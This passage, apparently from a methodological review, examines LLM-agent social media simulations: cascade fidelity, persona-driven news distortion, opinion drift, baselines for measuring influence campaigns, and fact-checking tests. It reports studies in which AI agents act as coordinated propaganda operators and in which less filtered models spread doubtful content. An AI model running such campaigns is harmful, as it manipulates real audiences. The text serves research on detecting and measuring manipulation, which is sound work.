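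The simulation was only moderately more toxic than the real platform overall, but its opening posts were almost four times as toxic as real ones, while its comments were slightly less toxic than real comments. The team tested possible causes in shorter, ten-day runs. Using neutral personas reduced toxicity by 47%, while removing only the political outlook made no clear difference. These results may not apply to the full simulation, because the ten-day runs were already about three times as toxic as the main ones, at 0.459.

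Topics seemed to match best, since 99.6% of simulated topics had a counterpart on Voat. But the agents had been given technology interests and links from Voat, and the test was lenient, accepting any pair of topics with a similarity of at least 0.5. In one run, the closest match for a topic about ranked-choice voting was one about Silicon Valley layoffs, with a similarity of 0.69. The test also checked only whether simulated topics appeared on Voat, not the reverse. A run produced about 24 topics and the Voat sample had 140, so a simulation could miss most of what Voat users discussed without lowering its score.

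Tomašević and colleagues call the forum a favourable first test and expect larger communities to show bigger mismatches. They also didn't trace any story through the network, which requires a different kind of data.

### Following stories through the network

Yang and colleagues tested OASIS on 198 real cascades, each involving 100 to 700 users, from two Twitter collections made for rumour detection. They gave the agents those users' profiles, follow links and earlier posts, released the original message, and compared the size, breadth and depth of the simulated and real cascades over time. Size and breadth followed the real curves with a normalised error of about 30%. Depth was clearly too small, as simulated stories spread outward from prominent accounts but were not passed along long enough chains of users. The team attributes this to its simplified feed and limited information about the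 users in the middle of a chain.

Thirty per cent is an average over many stories, and a researcher also needs to know which kinds of story a simulator gets wrong. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents with real reshare cascades and looked for patterns such as a star shape, in which the widest level holds at least three quarters of the accounts. Three of the patterns appeared in all three cascades with coded hateful language and in none of the three with openly confrontational language, so a simulator that is accurate for one kind of message may be inaccurate for another.

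The same study shows how much the results depend on the network data. Its rule-based comparison, the independent cascade model, reached only 182 of the 2,241 accounts (8%) in one hate cascade, even when every sharer was certain to pass the message to every follower. It reached 15% and 24% in two other hate cascades, and 87% in a harmless one. Most of the people who shared the hateful posts evidently found them by routes other than the recorded follower links, such as recommendations or search, and better personas could not make up for those missing routes.

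If a researcher invents the network, the results depend heavily on its design. In Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues' (2025) *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents*, a rumour reached between 0% and 83% of agents, depending on the network, the personas and how agents passed it on. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) varied how many agents shared a post at the start. The number needed to reach half of a 1,000-agent network depended strongly on the network's structure and the post's content.

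Yang and colleagues also used their million-agent run to compare true and false stories. They took four real news items, wrote a false version of each, and had the same well-followed account post both. In all four cases, more of the later posts resembled the false version in wording. This agrees with a study of 126,000 stories on Twitter by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, who found that false news travelled faster and farther than true news, mostly because people, rather than bots, spread it.

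The count is weak evidence that the agents believed the false stories or passed them on. A post that mocks or corrects a story shares its vocabulary, so it also counts as related. The true and false versions also resembled each other, and there were only four pairs in a single run. In another simulator, *MOSAIC* (2025), the result was the opposite, and false posts did not spread more than true ones.

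### Thirty rewrites of a news story

Stories can also change as they spread. Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*. They used ten news articles of 100 to 200 words and 21 personas, including a young parent, a medical expert and a conservative religious leader, all run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. An agent rewrote an article according to its persona and passed only its version to the next agent, and so on for 30 rewrites.

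An "auditor", a separate program that answers questions from a text, scored each version. It had prepared ten factual questions from the original article, and it checked how many of them the rewritten text still answered correctly. The score for a version is

misinformation index = number of the ten questions that the text no longer answers correctly

and a chain's propagation rate is the average index over its rewrites. The team labelled a rate of up to 1 "factual error", from 1 to 3 "lie" and above 3 "propaganda".

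In one experiment, the same persona filled all 30 positions in a chain. Of the 210 combinations of persona and article, 47 ended as factual errors, 97 as lies and 66 as propaganda. The young parent lost the most facts, with an average rate of 5.48, while the neutral news agency, the investigative journalist and the medical and technology experts stayed below 2. In the chains with the heaviest losses, the index usually jumped between the fifth and ninth rewrite and stayed high afterwards.

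In the other experiment, each chain held a random mixture of personas, and 179 of 210 chains reached the propaganda level. The mixed chains' average rates, 5.05 to 6.57, were about as bad as the worst single persona's. A plausible reason is that a persona rewriting its own text keeps the facts it kept last time, while each new persona drops different ones.

The labels are much stronger than the measurement supports. The index counts a missing fact in the same way as a false one, so an honest one-sentence summary could score as propaganda. The prompts also called for some of the distortion. For example, they instructed the left-wing persona to highlight inequality and corporate exploitation. On most platforms, people reshare a post without changing its words, and the original stays available.

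In some mixed chains about crime or health care, the index rose to 5 and later fell back to 1 or 0. Either the model restored facts missing from the text by guessing them or recalling them from its training, or the auditor had misjudged the earlier version.

The study did not compare the agents with people, so it cannot show that people would lose the same facts. It does show that instructions in a persona can make agents distort news heavily, which matters because early experiments had found that agents tended to move toward the truth.

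### The pull toward accurate beliefs

The classic demonstration is Chuang, Goyal and colleagues' (2023) *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*. Ten agents running on GPT-3.5 discussed 15 subjects with a known answer, such as whether global warming is a hoax. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another reacted to it. A classifier turned the reaction into an opinion from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The opinions began evenly spread, averaging 0.

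The agents' final average was −1.33 when the statement under discussion was false and 0.52 when it was true, so they rejected falsehoods more firmly than they accepted truths. Even when all ten began by strongly agreeing that global warming was a hoax, they ended at −1.3. Agents that answered the same question ten times without interacting also tended to move toward the truth, so persuasion by other agents cannot fully explain the shift. GPT-4 and the open model Vicuna showed the same tendency.

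The team could keep agents' opinions apart by adding a sentence to the prompt telling them to believe only what supported their views. For false statements, this roughly doubled the standard deviation of final opinions, from 0.60 to 1.24, but the average remained negative at −0.9.

Newer models still pull simulated opinions toward a position of their own, though it is not always the accurate one. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) measured this pull in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*. They let agents on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models argue about contested topics and fitted the changes in opinion to an equation:

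next opinion = λₐ × (average of the opinions it hears, including its own) + λ₀ × (its starting opinion) + λ_b × b

The three weights λ add up to 1, and b is a fixed opinion that depends on the model and the topic. Including b reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%.

The equation shows why the starting opinions matter so little. If everyone has equal influence, the group's average settles at

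(λ₀ × starting average + λ_b × b) / (λ₀ + λ_b)

Suppose a group starts at 1, firmly believing a rumour, while the model's own position b is −1. With λ₀ = 0.05 and λ_b = 0.15, the average settles at −0.5, so the group comes to reject the rumour although nobody was sceptical at the start. If λ₀ is 0, the group always ends at b, and λ_b affects only how quickly it gets there.

For a subject with a settled answer, b is probably close to that answer, which would reproduce Chuang and colleagues' result. On matters of opinion, b may be near the middle. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared 391 British participants with agents running on six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Participants gave their opinion on a subject such as universal basic income, read three Reddit comments and gave their opinion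 again. The models overused the neutral answer and, with minor exceptions, underused the extreme ones. They also changed position more often than people did, but by smaller amounts.

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* by Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) found another bias when twelve open models stood in for 341 people judging true and false political statements. The reasoning models tended to disagree with whatever statement they saw, while most of the others clustered at the midpoint of the scale. Eleven of the twelve also followed the opinions around them more closely than people did. *DEBATE* (2025), a benchmark based on 2,788 people talking in groups of four, likewise found that agents came to agree too readily, although training them on human data made them match people better.

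Conformity can also help a falsehood persist. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which agents accepted and spread false information with no deceiver in the group, and others in which false testimony persisted among honest agents after the deceiver had left. None of the 2026 studies repeats Chuang and colleagues' design with the latest models, but together they suggest that agents resist falsehoods the model recognises and may accept those it does not.

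### Why a false story may stall, and how to find out

If a false story stops spreading quickly among agents, the model's training may be the cause. Developers reward models for accurate and harmless answers, so an agent may decline to share a doubtful post no matter whom it is meant to represent. Chuang and colleagues suspected this because every model they tested had been trained this way.

To test for it, a researcher can keep the claims, personas and feed fixed and change only the model, for example by replacing a standard model with a version that has had less of this training. If the story now spreads, the training is a likely reason it didn't before. Yang and colleagues made this swap in a discussion about risk-taking, and the uncensored version of Llama moved to more extreme opinions than the standard one. The less filtered model may not be more realistic, so the researcher still has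 to compare it with people. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) used fine-tuning instead and found that training a model on an opinion shifted its built-in bias toward that opinion.

A model's prior knowledge can also stop a story from spreading. Someone who saw a pandemic rumour in 2020 had probably not seen a fact-check of it, but a later model may have been trained on dozens, so its agents may behave like people who have already read the correction. Instructing the model to ignore the fact-checks doesn't solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this approach on forecasting questions and found that a model can avoid mentioning information from its training while its forecasts still benefit from it.

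A better test uses claims newer than the model's training data, but models can often judge even these. According to *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026), this happens when a claim from a recent fact-check concerns an old event or when several older facts together settle it. A rumour that a new vaccine contains a tracking chip, for example, repeats an old claim about earlier vaccines. The researcher should therefore put each claim to the model many times, with no persona and no other agents, and keep only those on which its answers are close to guesswork. A rumour about a hospital in an invented town works well, because nothing in the training data can settle it.

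Each false claim also needs an equally unfamiliar true one. Without it, a researcher cannot tell whether the agents recognise falsehood or avoid everything they cannot confirm. With both kinds of claim, the results can separate the causes:

- If agents reject old false claims but share new false ones as often as new true ones, prior knowledge is the likely cause.
- If they hold back on all new claims, and a less filtered model does not, the training has probably made them cautious.
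- If the story stalls with both models and with both old and new claims, the cause may lie in the personas, the feed or the network.

Finding no difference between old and new claims is harder to interpret. *Test of Time* (2025) evaluated eight models on mathematics and physics questions covering 26 months and found no drop in performance after the models' training data ended, although researchers often treat such a drop as the sign of memorised answers. The final comparison has to be with people, who should judge the new claims before fact-checkers do.

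### The same pattern from different rules

Suppose a simulation passes all these tests and its false stories spread exactly as far as real ones. It may still do so for the wrong reasons. Take two invented platforms on which a story starts from a single post. On the first, each post reaches 18 people, and 5% of them share it. On the second, each post reaches nine people, and 10% share it. Either way, a post leads to 0.9 further posts on average, and the expected size of the cascade is

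1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

Now both platforms limit every post to nine readers. On the first, each post leads to only 0.45 further posts, and the expected cascade size falls from 10 to 1.8. On the second, nothing changes. A researcher who had compared only cascade sizes before the limit could not have distinguished the two platforms. Comparing the number of readers would have revealed the difference, since a cascade then reached about 180 people on the first platform and 90 on the second.

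This happens with language-model agents too. In the simulated town of *Generative Agents*, word of the Valentine's Day party reached 13 of the 25 agents, and five attended. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) came close to these numbers without reflection or planning. It used two simple formulas fitted to a language model's decisions, one for telling a friend and one for attending. With about six acquaintances per agent, the news reached 11.4 agents on average and 4.5 attended. When every informed agent could talk to everyone, the news reached all 25. The party's limited reach therefore seems to depend mainly on who knew whom, and the published numbers are poor evidence that the agents' reflection and planning mattered.

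In *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*, He, Wallis and colleagues (2024) report that communities formed among 33,299 chatbots on a simulated social network. The communities formed around a shared language and, among the English-speaking bots, around similar content. They interpret this as homophily, a preference for similar accounts that is familiar in humans. But such communities would also form if the feed showed each bot similar posts, or if bots tended to answer in the language of the last message.

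Sometimes a simulation matches a real platform because the pattern was programmed in. In the Voat simulation, a few agents were much more active than the rest, as on a real forum, but only because the team had drawn their action budgets from an unequal distribution. Agents in a thread also began to sound alike, as people do in conversation. That similarity faded over the next few turns and then levelled off, which is consistent with the prompt including at most three earlier messages. The agents were reusing words still in their prompts, and the team found no lasting adjustment to a partner's style.

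Researchers can learn more about the mechanism by checking individual steps. When Pohl and colleagues supplied each participant's real starting opinion, five of the six models showed no systematic error in the average final opinion. But the agents made many small changes of opinion, while people mostly kept theirs and occasionally made a large change. Over many rounds, that difference could change a simulation's outcome, and the team warns that opinions would drift even from a realistic start.

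Another check is to repeat an experiment whose results with people are already known. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave randomly chosen online comments an initial like or dislike and watched how other people voted. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with agents. The agents' final scores were close to the human ones when a comment started with a like. When it started with a dislike, people tended to push the score back up, while the agents responded with more dislikes or fewer likes.

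## Measuring manipulation against a population without manipulators

Simulated audiences change their minds even when nobody is trying to persuade them. ScienceAlert's *1000 ai agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* describes experiments by De Marzo and colleagues in which groups of language-model agents reached a consensus on their own. Llama 3 70B agents could do this in groups of up to about 30, GPT-4o agents in groups of up to about 80, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested. If a researcher adds manipulators to such a population and opinions shift, part of the shift might have happened anyway, and how much depends on the model and the number of agents.

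Researchers use two comparisons to measure manipulation. A matched baseline is another run with the same agents, platform and settings but no operators. An in-run comparison group is the ordinary-user agents in the same run as the operators.

Suppose operators spread doubt about Marta's hospital. With a matched baseline, the researcher compares Marta's final trust in the hospital with her final trust in a run without operators. The difference includes the effects of the posts she saw directly and of whatever reached her through friends. With an in-run comparison group, the researcher compares the operators' posts with Marta's to learn how the two kinds of account behave, which helps detect operators. But Marta has been reading the operators' posts since the first step, so she cannot represent a user the campaign never reached.

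### The same civilians, with and without operators

In IO Factory, Olejnik and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 13 replicates that matched a baseline run with an active run. Both runs had 10,000 civilians. The active run added 1,000 operators and a coordinating program that guided them but never posted. The campaign tried to raise trust in Russia and support for eating insects in one experiment, and to lower trust in public institutions in the other.

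Each civilian has a number from 0 to 10 for each of these attitudes. The civilians never answer a questionnaire. When one of them encounters a post, the program may record an exposure, and a language model acting as a judge then scores the post. A formula turns the scores into a change in the civilian's number:

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

The program adds Δ to the old value and keeps the result between 0 and 10. The example values below are invented.

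| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | How persuasive the judge rates the post | 0.6 |
| τ | How much this civilian trusts the post's source | 0.5 |
| u | How strongly this civilian updates in general | 1 |
| r | Repetition weight, which is 1 at the first exposure | 1 |
| λ | Update rate for this attitude | 0.2 |
| d | Direction in which the post points | −1 (down) |
| γ | How confident the judge is in its reading | 0.8 |

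If Marta's trust in public institutions starts at 5, this post changes it by −0.048, to 4.952. If she encounters the same post again, the repetition weight shrinks according to

r = max(ρ_min, ρⁿ)

where n is the number of times she has already encountered it, ρ is the decay factor and ρ_min is a floor. With an invented ρ of 0.5, the second exposure lowers her trust by 0.024 and the third by 0.012. With a floor of 0.2, every exposure after that lowers it by 0.0096.

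Olejnik and colleagues then average the values of all the civilians and calculate the directional lift, which is how much further the audience moved toward the campaign's target than it did in the baseline:

L = q × [(active end − active start) − (baseline end − baseline start)]

Each of the four terms is the civilians' average value at the start or end of a run. The sign q is 1 if the campaign aims to raise the attitude and −1 if it aims to lower it, so a positive lift means movement in the campaign's direction relative to the baseline. The researchers calculate L separately for each replicate and each attitude. Suppose a campaign aims to lower trust in institutions, and average trust falls from 5.0 to 4.7 in the active run and from 5.0 to 4.9 in the baseline (invented figures again). The lift is −1 × [(−0.3) − (−0.1)] = 0.2. Without the baseline, the researcher would have attributed a change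 of 0.3 to the campaign.

| Attitude | Campaign's aim | Average lift | Exposures that changed a civilian's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for eating insects | Raise | 0.132 | 29.3% |
| Trust in Russia | Raise | 0.130 | 33.5% |
| Trust in public institutions | Lower | 0.336 | 90.4% |

These are small movements on a 0–10 scale. A lift of 0.13 is equivalent to about one civilian in 77 going from 0 to 10 while nobody else moved. The actual movement was more widespread, since the program processed about 50 exposures per civilian in the first experiment and 60 in the second, but it was still uneven. In the experiment on public institutions, the campaign also pushed the civilians' values further apart, with the team's measure of spread averaging 3.87 in the baseline runs and 4.71 in the active ones.

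### What the update rule settles in advance

Much of the result depends on the formula the researchers chose. Because λ multiplies everything else in the formula, doubling it doubles every step. As long as few civilians reach the ends of the scale and the posts stay the same, the lift also roughly doubles, from 0.132 to about 0.26, with no change in the campaign.

The formula also makes a positive lift very likely. A post that points down can only lower a civilian's value or leave it unchanged, so no civilian reads an attack on public institutions and trusts them more. Operators who post in the assigned direction will therefore move the average that way unless their posts reach nobody, the judge finds them irrelevant or other posts push back hard enough. The positive lifts mainly confirm that the operators' posts reached civilians and that the judge could tell which way they pointed. Olejnik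 and colleagues present the rule as a way of stating assumptions about persuasion openly instead of leaving them inside a language model. This is a real advantage because a reader can object that λ is too high, while a prompt is hard to dispute in that way.

The rule also limits comparisons between attitudes. Each attitude has its own λ, so the larger lift for public institutions does not show that trust in institutions is easier to damage than trust in Russia is to build. The team therefore interprets the two experiments separately. Comparisons are safer when the attitude and the rule stay the same and only one condition changes. If a warning label halves the lift under one value of λ, it should roughly halve the lift under another.

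The judge introduces errors of its own. The reported runs used Gemma 4 31B, and the system uses language models both to write and to judge posts, so the same model was probably judging posts it had written. The team used the same judge settings in both runs, which keeps the comparison internally consistent. But if the judge overrates campaign posts, the error falls mostly on the active run, where those posts appear, so subtracting the other run's score doesn't remove it from the lift.

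The active run also has 11,000 accounts, compared with 10,000 in the baseline, so some of the lift could in principle come from more accounts and posts competing for space in feeds. A third run with 1,000 extra accounts that post about something unrelated would separate the campaign's effect from the effect of adding accounts. IO Factory has a "silent-control run" setting that skips the stages in which operators prepare and publish campaign material, but the reported lifts all compare the campaign with a run that has no operators.

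### Why 10,000 agents can count as one observation

Each average lift is calculated from 13 numbers, one per matched pair, although the 26 runs in those pairs contain 260,000 civilian records. The team based its statistics on the 13 pairs because civilians in the same run influence each other. If a popular account shares a campaign post early in one run, thousands of civilians may shift together, while in the next run the same post may barely spread. Treating those thousands as separate pieces of evidence would make one accident look like a reliable effect.

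A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much information the correlation removes:

effective sample = n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

where n is the number of agents in a run and c is the correlation between any two of them. With 10,000 agents and an invented correlation of only 0.01, the effective sample is 99. Raising the population to 100,000 brings it to just under 100. Extra agents are therefore no substitute for extra runs. Olejnik and colleagues did run 100,000 civilians with 10,000 operators, but only to show that the system could handle them, and they drew their evidence about lift from the smaller matched runs.

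Their significance test follows the same logic. If the operators had no effect, each of the 13 differences would be as likely to point away from the campaign's target as toward it. That gives 2¹³ = 8,192 equally likely patterns of signs, and the chance that all 13 point the same way is 2/8,192, or about 0.0002. All three lifts were significant at p < 0.001 after a correction for testing three outcomes, so very few of the differences can have pointed away from the target. With three pairs, the same test could not give a p-value below 2/8, or 0.25, however strong the campaign. It takes at least six pairs to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

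Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested whether conversation changes agents in ways a researcher might overlook. They made eight copies of one model with the same system prompt and gave each copy one of two short private briefs about dividing a public budget. In some runs the copies then talked in pairs for 30 rounds, and in others they never talked. Every copy answered an unrelated ten-item personality questionnaire before and after. The total change across the five traits was 0.917 points larger with conversation than without in one budget scenario and 0.912 in the other, or about 0.18 points per trait.

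Much of this shift occurred even without interaction. When each agent instead wrote to itself for the same number of model calls, its answers moved about three quarters as far. Talking to others produced a larger shift than writing alone in both scenarios, but with so few runs the difference could easily have been chance. A shift in the average also does not prove that agents in a run come to resemble each other. A simpler and better argument for counting runs, which Zheng and colleagues also make, is that agents in a run share a history and affect one another's outcomes. They conclude that each interacting population is one replicate, and they use the run as the unit in their main tests.

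### Comparing operators with the users around them

The 2025 preprint by Orlando and colleagues describes simulations with 40 ordinary agents and 10 operators, repeated three times in each of three settings. The settings differed in how much the operators knew about one another, but all included operators. The "organic agent baseline" in the results is therefore the ordinary agents in the same runs, not a population without a campaign. The version published in April 2026 has ten repeats per setting.

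The team measured how similar the posts were by comparing every pair as vectors, with 1 as the closest match. The ranges below cover the three settings.

| Measure | Operators | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of posts, three repeats | 0.89–0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of posts, ten repeats | 0.86–0.91 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Overlap in the posts they re-shared, ten repeats | 0.27–0.35 | 0.11 |

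The similarity gap, roughly 0.9 against 0.62, is large and remained when the team ran more repeats. On these measures, operators are easy to tell apart from the agents around them, even though every agent runs on the same model and reads the same kind of feed.

Part of the gap comes from the prompts, which give the operators the same candidate and hashtag but give the ordinary agents opposing views. People who agree would probably write more alike even without a campaign. A fairer comparison group would be ordinary agents who all agree, which would show how much of the similarity comes from the campaign and how much from shared opinion.

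The ordinary agents were also exposed to the campaign. They re-shared each operator post an average of 0.75 times in the loosest setting and 1.19 times in the most organised one. If this exposure makes ordinary agents sound more like operators, the gap between the two groups is smaller than it would be if the ordinary agents had never met an operator. Suppose operators score 0.90, and ordinary agents score 0.62 during the campaign but would score 0.50 in a run without operators. The gap within the run is 0.28, but the gap from an unexposed population is 0.40. The ordinary agents' score hardly changed between settings, which suggests that the operators' level of organisation did not affect it. Comparing these settings cannot show whether the operators' presence affected the score, because every setting included operators.

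A matched baseline matters less for the hashtag. Only the operators had it at the start, so without them nobody would have used it, barring a coincidence, and any use by ordinary agents traces back to the campaign. The hashtag shows how far the campaign's material spread, but an agent can pass it on without changing its opinion, and the team says that using it does not necessarily mean endorsing the campaign.

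In the preprint, more than 80% of ordinary agents who agreed with the campaign had adopted the hashtag after exposure to only ten operator posts. Those who disagreed needed many more exposures, and their adoption rose gradually. Both exposure counts are too low because they omit posts that reached an agent's feed from operators it neither followed nor had interacted with. The fast adoption also results partly from the definitions. Re-sharing an operator's post that contains the hashtag counts both as contact with an operator and as adopting the hashtag, so for many sympathetic agents the two happened in the same action.

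The share of original posts that contained the hashtag rose from 42% to 54% as the operators became more organised, but this figure is easy to misread because it includes posts by the operators, who were instructed to use the hashtag. The percentages and their standard deviations are also identical in the two versions of the paper, although the number of repeats rose from three to ten, so they probably still describe the original three runs.

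The problem of units recurs in the team's significance tests. The team did not test the network measures because it had only three data points per setting, and later ten. But it tested the similarity of posts across all pairs of posts, and found the rise from 0.86 to 0.87 between two settings significant at p < 0.001. Pairs are even less independent than agents, because ten operators form 45 pairs and each operator belongs to nine of them. The large difference between operators and ordinary agents would almost certainly remain significant in a test on ten runs, but a difference of 0.01 might not.

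A later simulation ran 400 ordinary agents and 100 operators for 300 steps. Each agent had a 4% chance of acting at each step, or about 12 turns on average. The operators' posts were as similar as before (0.86 to 0.91), and operators who knew their teammates again coordinated more closely. The team does not report how similar the ordinary agents' posts were or how much results varied across repeats, so this run is better evidence for the coordination finding than for the comparison with ordinary users. In the university's announcement, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, Ballon calls the larger run's results consistent with the first and reports that Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, noted that the study was only a simulation.

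### What subtracting a baseline cancels

A matched baseline removes any movement that happens equally in both runs, but it does not correct for agents that react to the campaign more strongly or weakly than people would. The following example uses invented numbers for one attitude on a 0–10 scale.

| Population | Movement in the baseline | Movement in the active run | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
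| Agents that drift but react as people do | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Agents that drift and react three times as strongly | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Agents that drift and react a fifth as strongly | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.02 |

Agents in the second row drift by 0.4 for reasons that have nothing to do with human behavior, but the drift cancels and the lift is still correct. The drift also cancels in the last two rows, but the lift is three times its correct size in one and a fifth of it in the other. A researcher could not detect this error from the two runs, because the size of the agents' reaction appears only in the active run.

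The equation that Probine and colleagues fitted to agents' opinions shows the same thing more exactly. Its weights are λₐ for the opinions an agent hears, λ₀ for its starting opinion and λ_b for the language model's own position b. Suppose a campaign adds a constant push δ to what everyone hears. When both runs have settled, the difference between them is

lift = λₐ × δ / (λ₀ + λ_b)

The lift no longer depends on the model's position b, so it doesn't matter whether the model leans left or right, but it still depends on λ_b, the strength of the pull toward b. With λ₀ = 0.05 and a push of 0.1, the lift is 0.4 when λ_b = 0.15 but only 0.15 when λ_b = 0.35, because a stronger pull toward b makes the model harder to push. A team that switched models could therefore get a very different lift from an identical campaign.

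Subtracting the baseline can fail to cancel drift if attitudes reach the end of the scale. If civilians in the baseline drift up to 10 by themselves, a campaign that aims to raise the same attitude cannot raise it further, and the lift will be close to zero even though the campaign might have worked on people who had not drifted.

Comparing only the start and end of a run can also miss an effect on timing. Puelma Touzel and colleagues surveyed every agent in their simulated election on Mastodon at each half-hour step of a 24-hour day. The favourite's early lead faded gradually in the control run, but it was mostly gone after about five steps when one of the 20 agents was a manipulator. Both runs ended with no clear lead, so a formula based only on the start and end would give a lift near zero, while the curves suggest that the manipulator sped up a decline that was already happening.

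Those curves are weak evidence, since the team ran each condition only once for each population size. The manipulator also replaced one of the voters and had a base rate of ten visits to the app per day instead of five, so the two runs differed in more than its goal. A stricter control would have kept an ordinary voter in that place and given it the same base rate of ten visits. Since one manipulator made no visible difference among 100 agents, the researchers suggest that the number of manipulators would have to grow with the population to have the same effect.

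### Agents that follow others too readily

Several of the studies described earlier that compared agents with people found that agents follow the opinions around them too closely. A study published in November 2026 measured this on a scale that researchers can use in a model of how behaviour spreads. According to Век's *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, the study is by Mingmin Feng, Eric Hitz and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Corvinus University of Budapest, and appeared in the journal *npj Complexity*.

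The comparison starts with two earlier experiments on people. Participants chose between hypothetical options or kept what they had. In one experiment the options were energy policies, and the description included the share of other people who supported each policy. In the other they were messaging apps, and participants learned how many of their acquaintances already used each one. *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (2024) explains how such choices yield a threshold for each person, the amount of adoption around them at which they adopt too. An option has a value from its own features and a social value that grows with the number of adopters. The threshold is the point at which the two together exceed the value of staying put:

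threshold = (value of staying put − value of the features) / value of each further adopter

Suppose keeping her current app is worth 0 to Marta and the features of a new app are worth −0.6, because switching is a nuisance. If the new app's value to her rises by 0.2 for every 10% of her acquaintances who use it, her threshold for adopting it is 30%. Some people have a threshold of zero and adopt without social pressure. They were less common for the messaging app than for the energy policies, so a threshold measured for one decision does not apply to another.

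Feng and colleagues gave five language models the same tasks as 277 people in the policy experiment and 284 in the app experiment. The models generally had lower thresholds than the people, meaning they needed to see fewer others make a choice before making it themselves. The team then ran 155,520 simulations of adoption on 18 real friendship networks of American teenagers, replacing a growing share of the people with agents. The behaviour spread further as the share of agents grew, and even a small share could raise the final level of adoption.

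If an agent's threshold is too low, the simulation can show lift that would not occur with real people. Suppose each tenth of acquaintances adds 0.3 for Marta's agent instead of 0.2, so that its threshold is 20%. In the baseline, 5% of its acquaintances use the app, and neither the agent nor the real Marta would switch. When operators raise the figure to 25%, the agent switches but the real Marta would not. The simulation therefore shows a successful campaign that would have failed with real people, even though the baseline was perfectly matched, with the same agent, network and settings in both runs.

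Simulations do not always exaggerate influence. Feng and colleagues gave their models the number of adopters in a structured question. They did not put agents on a platform or observe them persuading anyone. When Choi and colleagues described a person's friends in the persona, the friends had almost no effect on the models' responses. How strongly an agent responds to others seems to depend on where the information about them appears in the prompt. Neither study measured the effect of a feed full of posts that agree with each other, which lies somewhere between these two cases. Agents can also be too hard to persuade, for example when a campaign promotes a claim that the model learned to reject in training.

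A baseline run could look just like a real forum and still be full of agents that would overreact to operators. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, a preprint, compares nine open models with people playing a cooperation game on a network. The researchers selected a model that reproduced the early fall and later levelling off of cooperation among people. But its agents differed from one another less than people did, and they responded differently to whether their neighbours had cooperated. Adding some agents that acted at random improved parts of the match but did not remove the difference in responses.

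Repeating an experiment whose effect on people is known, as Yang and colleagues did with likes on comments, can also provide a rough correction. If agents move 0.3 where people moved 0.1, the agents' lift in a similar study is probably about three times too large. The correction depends on how similar the two studies are, since the ratio may differ for another topic, audience or kind of message.

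Findings of little or no effect are also useful here. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) combined two large panels of Americans, one from the 2020 election and one from the pandemic, with tracking data on their online activity. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a statistically significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. Simulated users can be tested in a similar way by having them judge claims before and after reading an ordinary feed with some false stories and no operators. If they become much worse at it, they are probably more impressionable than the people they simulate, and a campaign aimed at them will look more effective than it would be on real people. The opposite result would be less informative, because Garrett's panels concern ordinary social media use rather than a concentrated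 campaign, and an average close to zero can hide larger effects on a small group.

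## Testing moderation and feed changes on simulated users

Researchers can test a platform rule with matched runs, as they would a manipulation campaign, but here the runs differ only in that rule, not in whether operators are present. The control run keeps the usual rules. The other run might let a fact-checker delete posts, so that the false story about Marta's hospital can disappear from her feed. If the story spreads less in that run, and the gap is larger than the usual variation between runs, the rule caused the difference.

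Each run again counts as one observation, unless every agent reads alone. In that case the researcher can randomly assign agents to different rules and count each agent separately.

Changing only one thing is difficult because many rules reach the agents as text in their prompts. If a sentence about fact-checkers makes agents more willing to comment on everything, the comparison measures that effect along with the effect of fact-checking.

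### Fact-checking false posts

The simulator *MOSAIC*, from researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares three kinds of fact-checking with no fact-checking. The researchers gave 204 people in the United States a short survey about their demographics, hobbies, goals, friendships, major life events and handling of money. A program then inserted each person's answers into ready-made sentences to create a persona.

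The team tested whether the agents reacted like people by showing the participants and their agents the same 30 posts, three of them false. It then used a t-test to compare the two groups' average number of reactions per post. The test divides the difference between the averages by its standard error, which measures how uncertain that difference is.

| Reaction | People compared with agents, per post | t | p | Approximate 95% range |
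|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 2.17 more | 1.33 | 0.19 | 1.1 fewer to 5.4 more |
| Comments | 1.87 fewer | −1.05 | 0.30 | 5.4 fewer to 1.7 more |
| Shares | 0.80 more | 2.11 | 0.04 | 0.04 to 1.6 more |

The last column is calculated from the others. For likes, the standard error is 2.17 divided by 1.33, or 1.63, and the range extends about two standard errors on either side of 2.17.

The team found no significant difference in likes or comments and a marginal one in shares, and concluded that the agents closely mirror people. But a high p-value means only that chance could easily produce such a difference between two groups that behave alike. A study with too few posts could also give a high p-value when the groups behave quite differently. These figures suggest that people might give anywhere from one fewer to five more likes per post than agents. To show that the groups are practically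 equal, a researcher has to choose a margin in advance, such as one reaction per post, and check that the whole range of plausible differences lies inside it, which is not the case here for likes, comments or shares.

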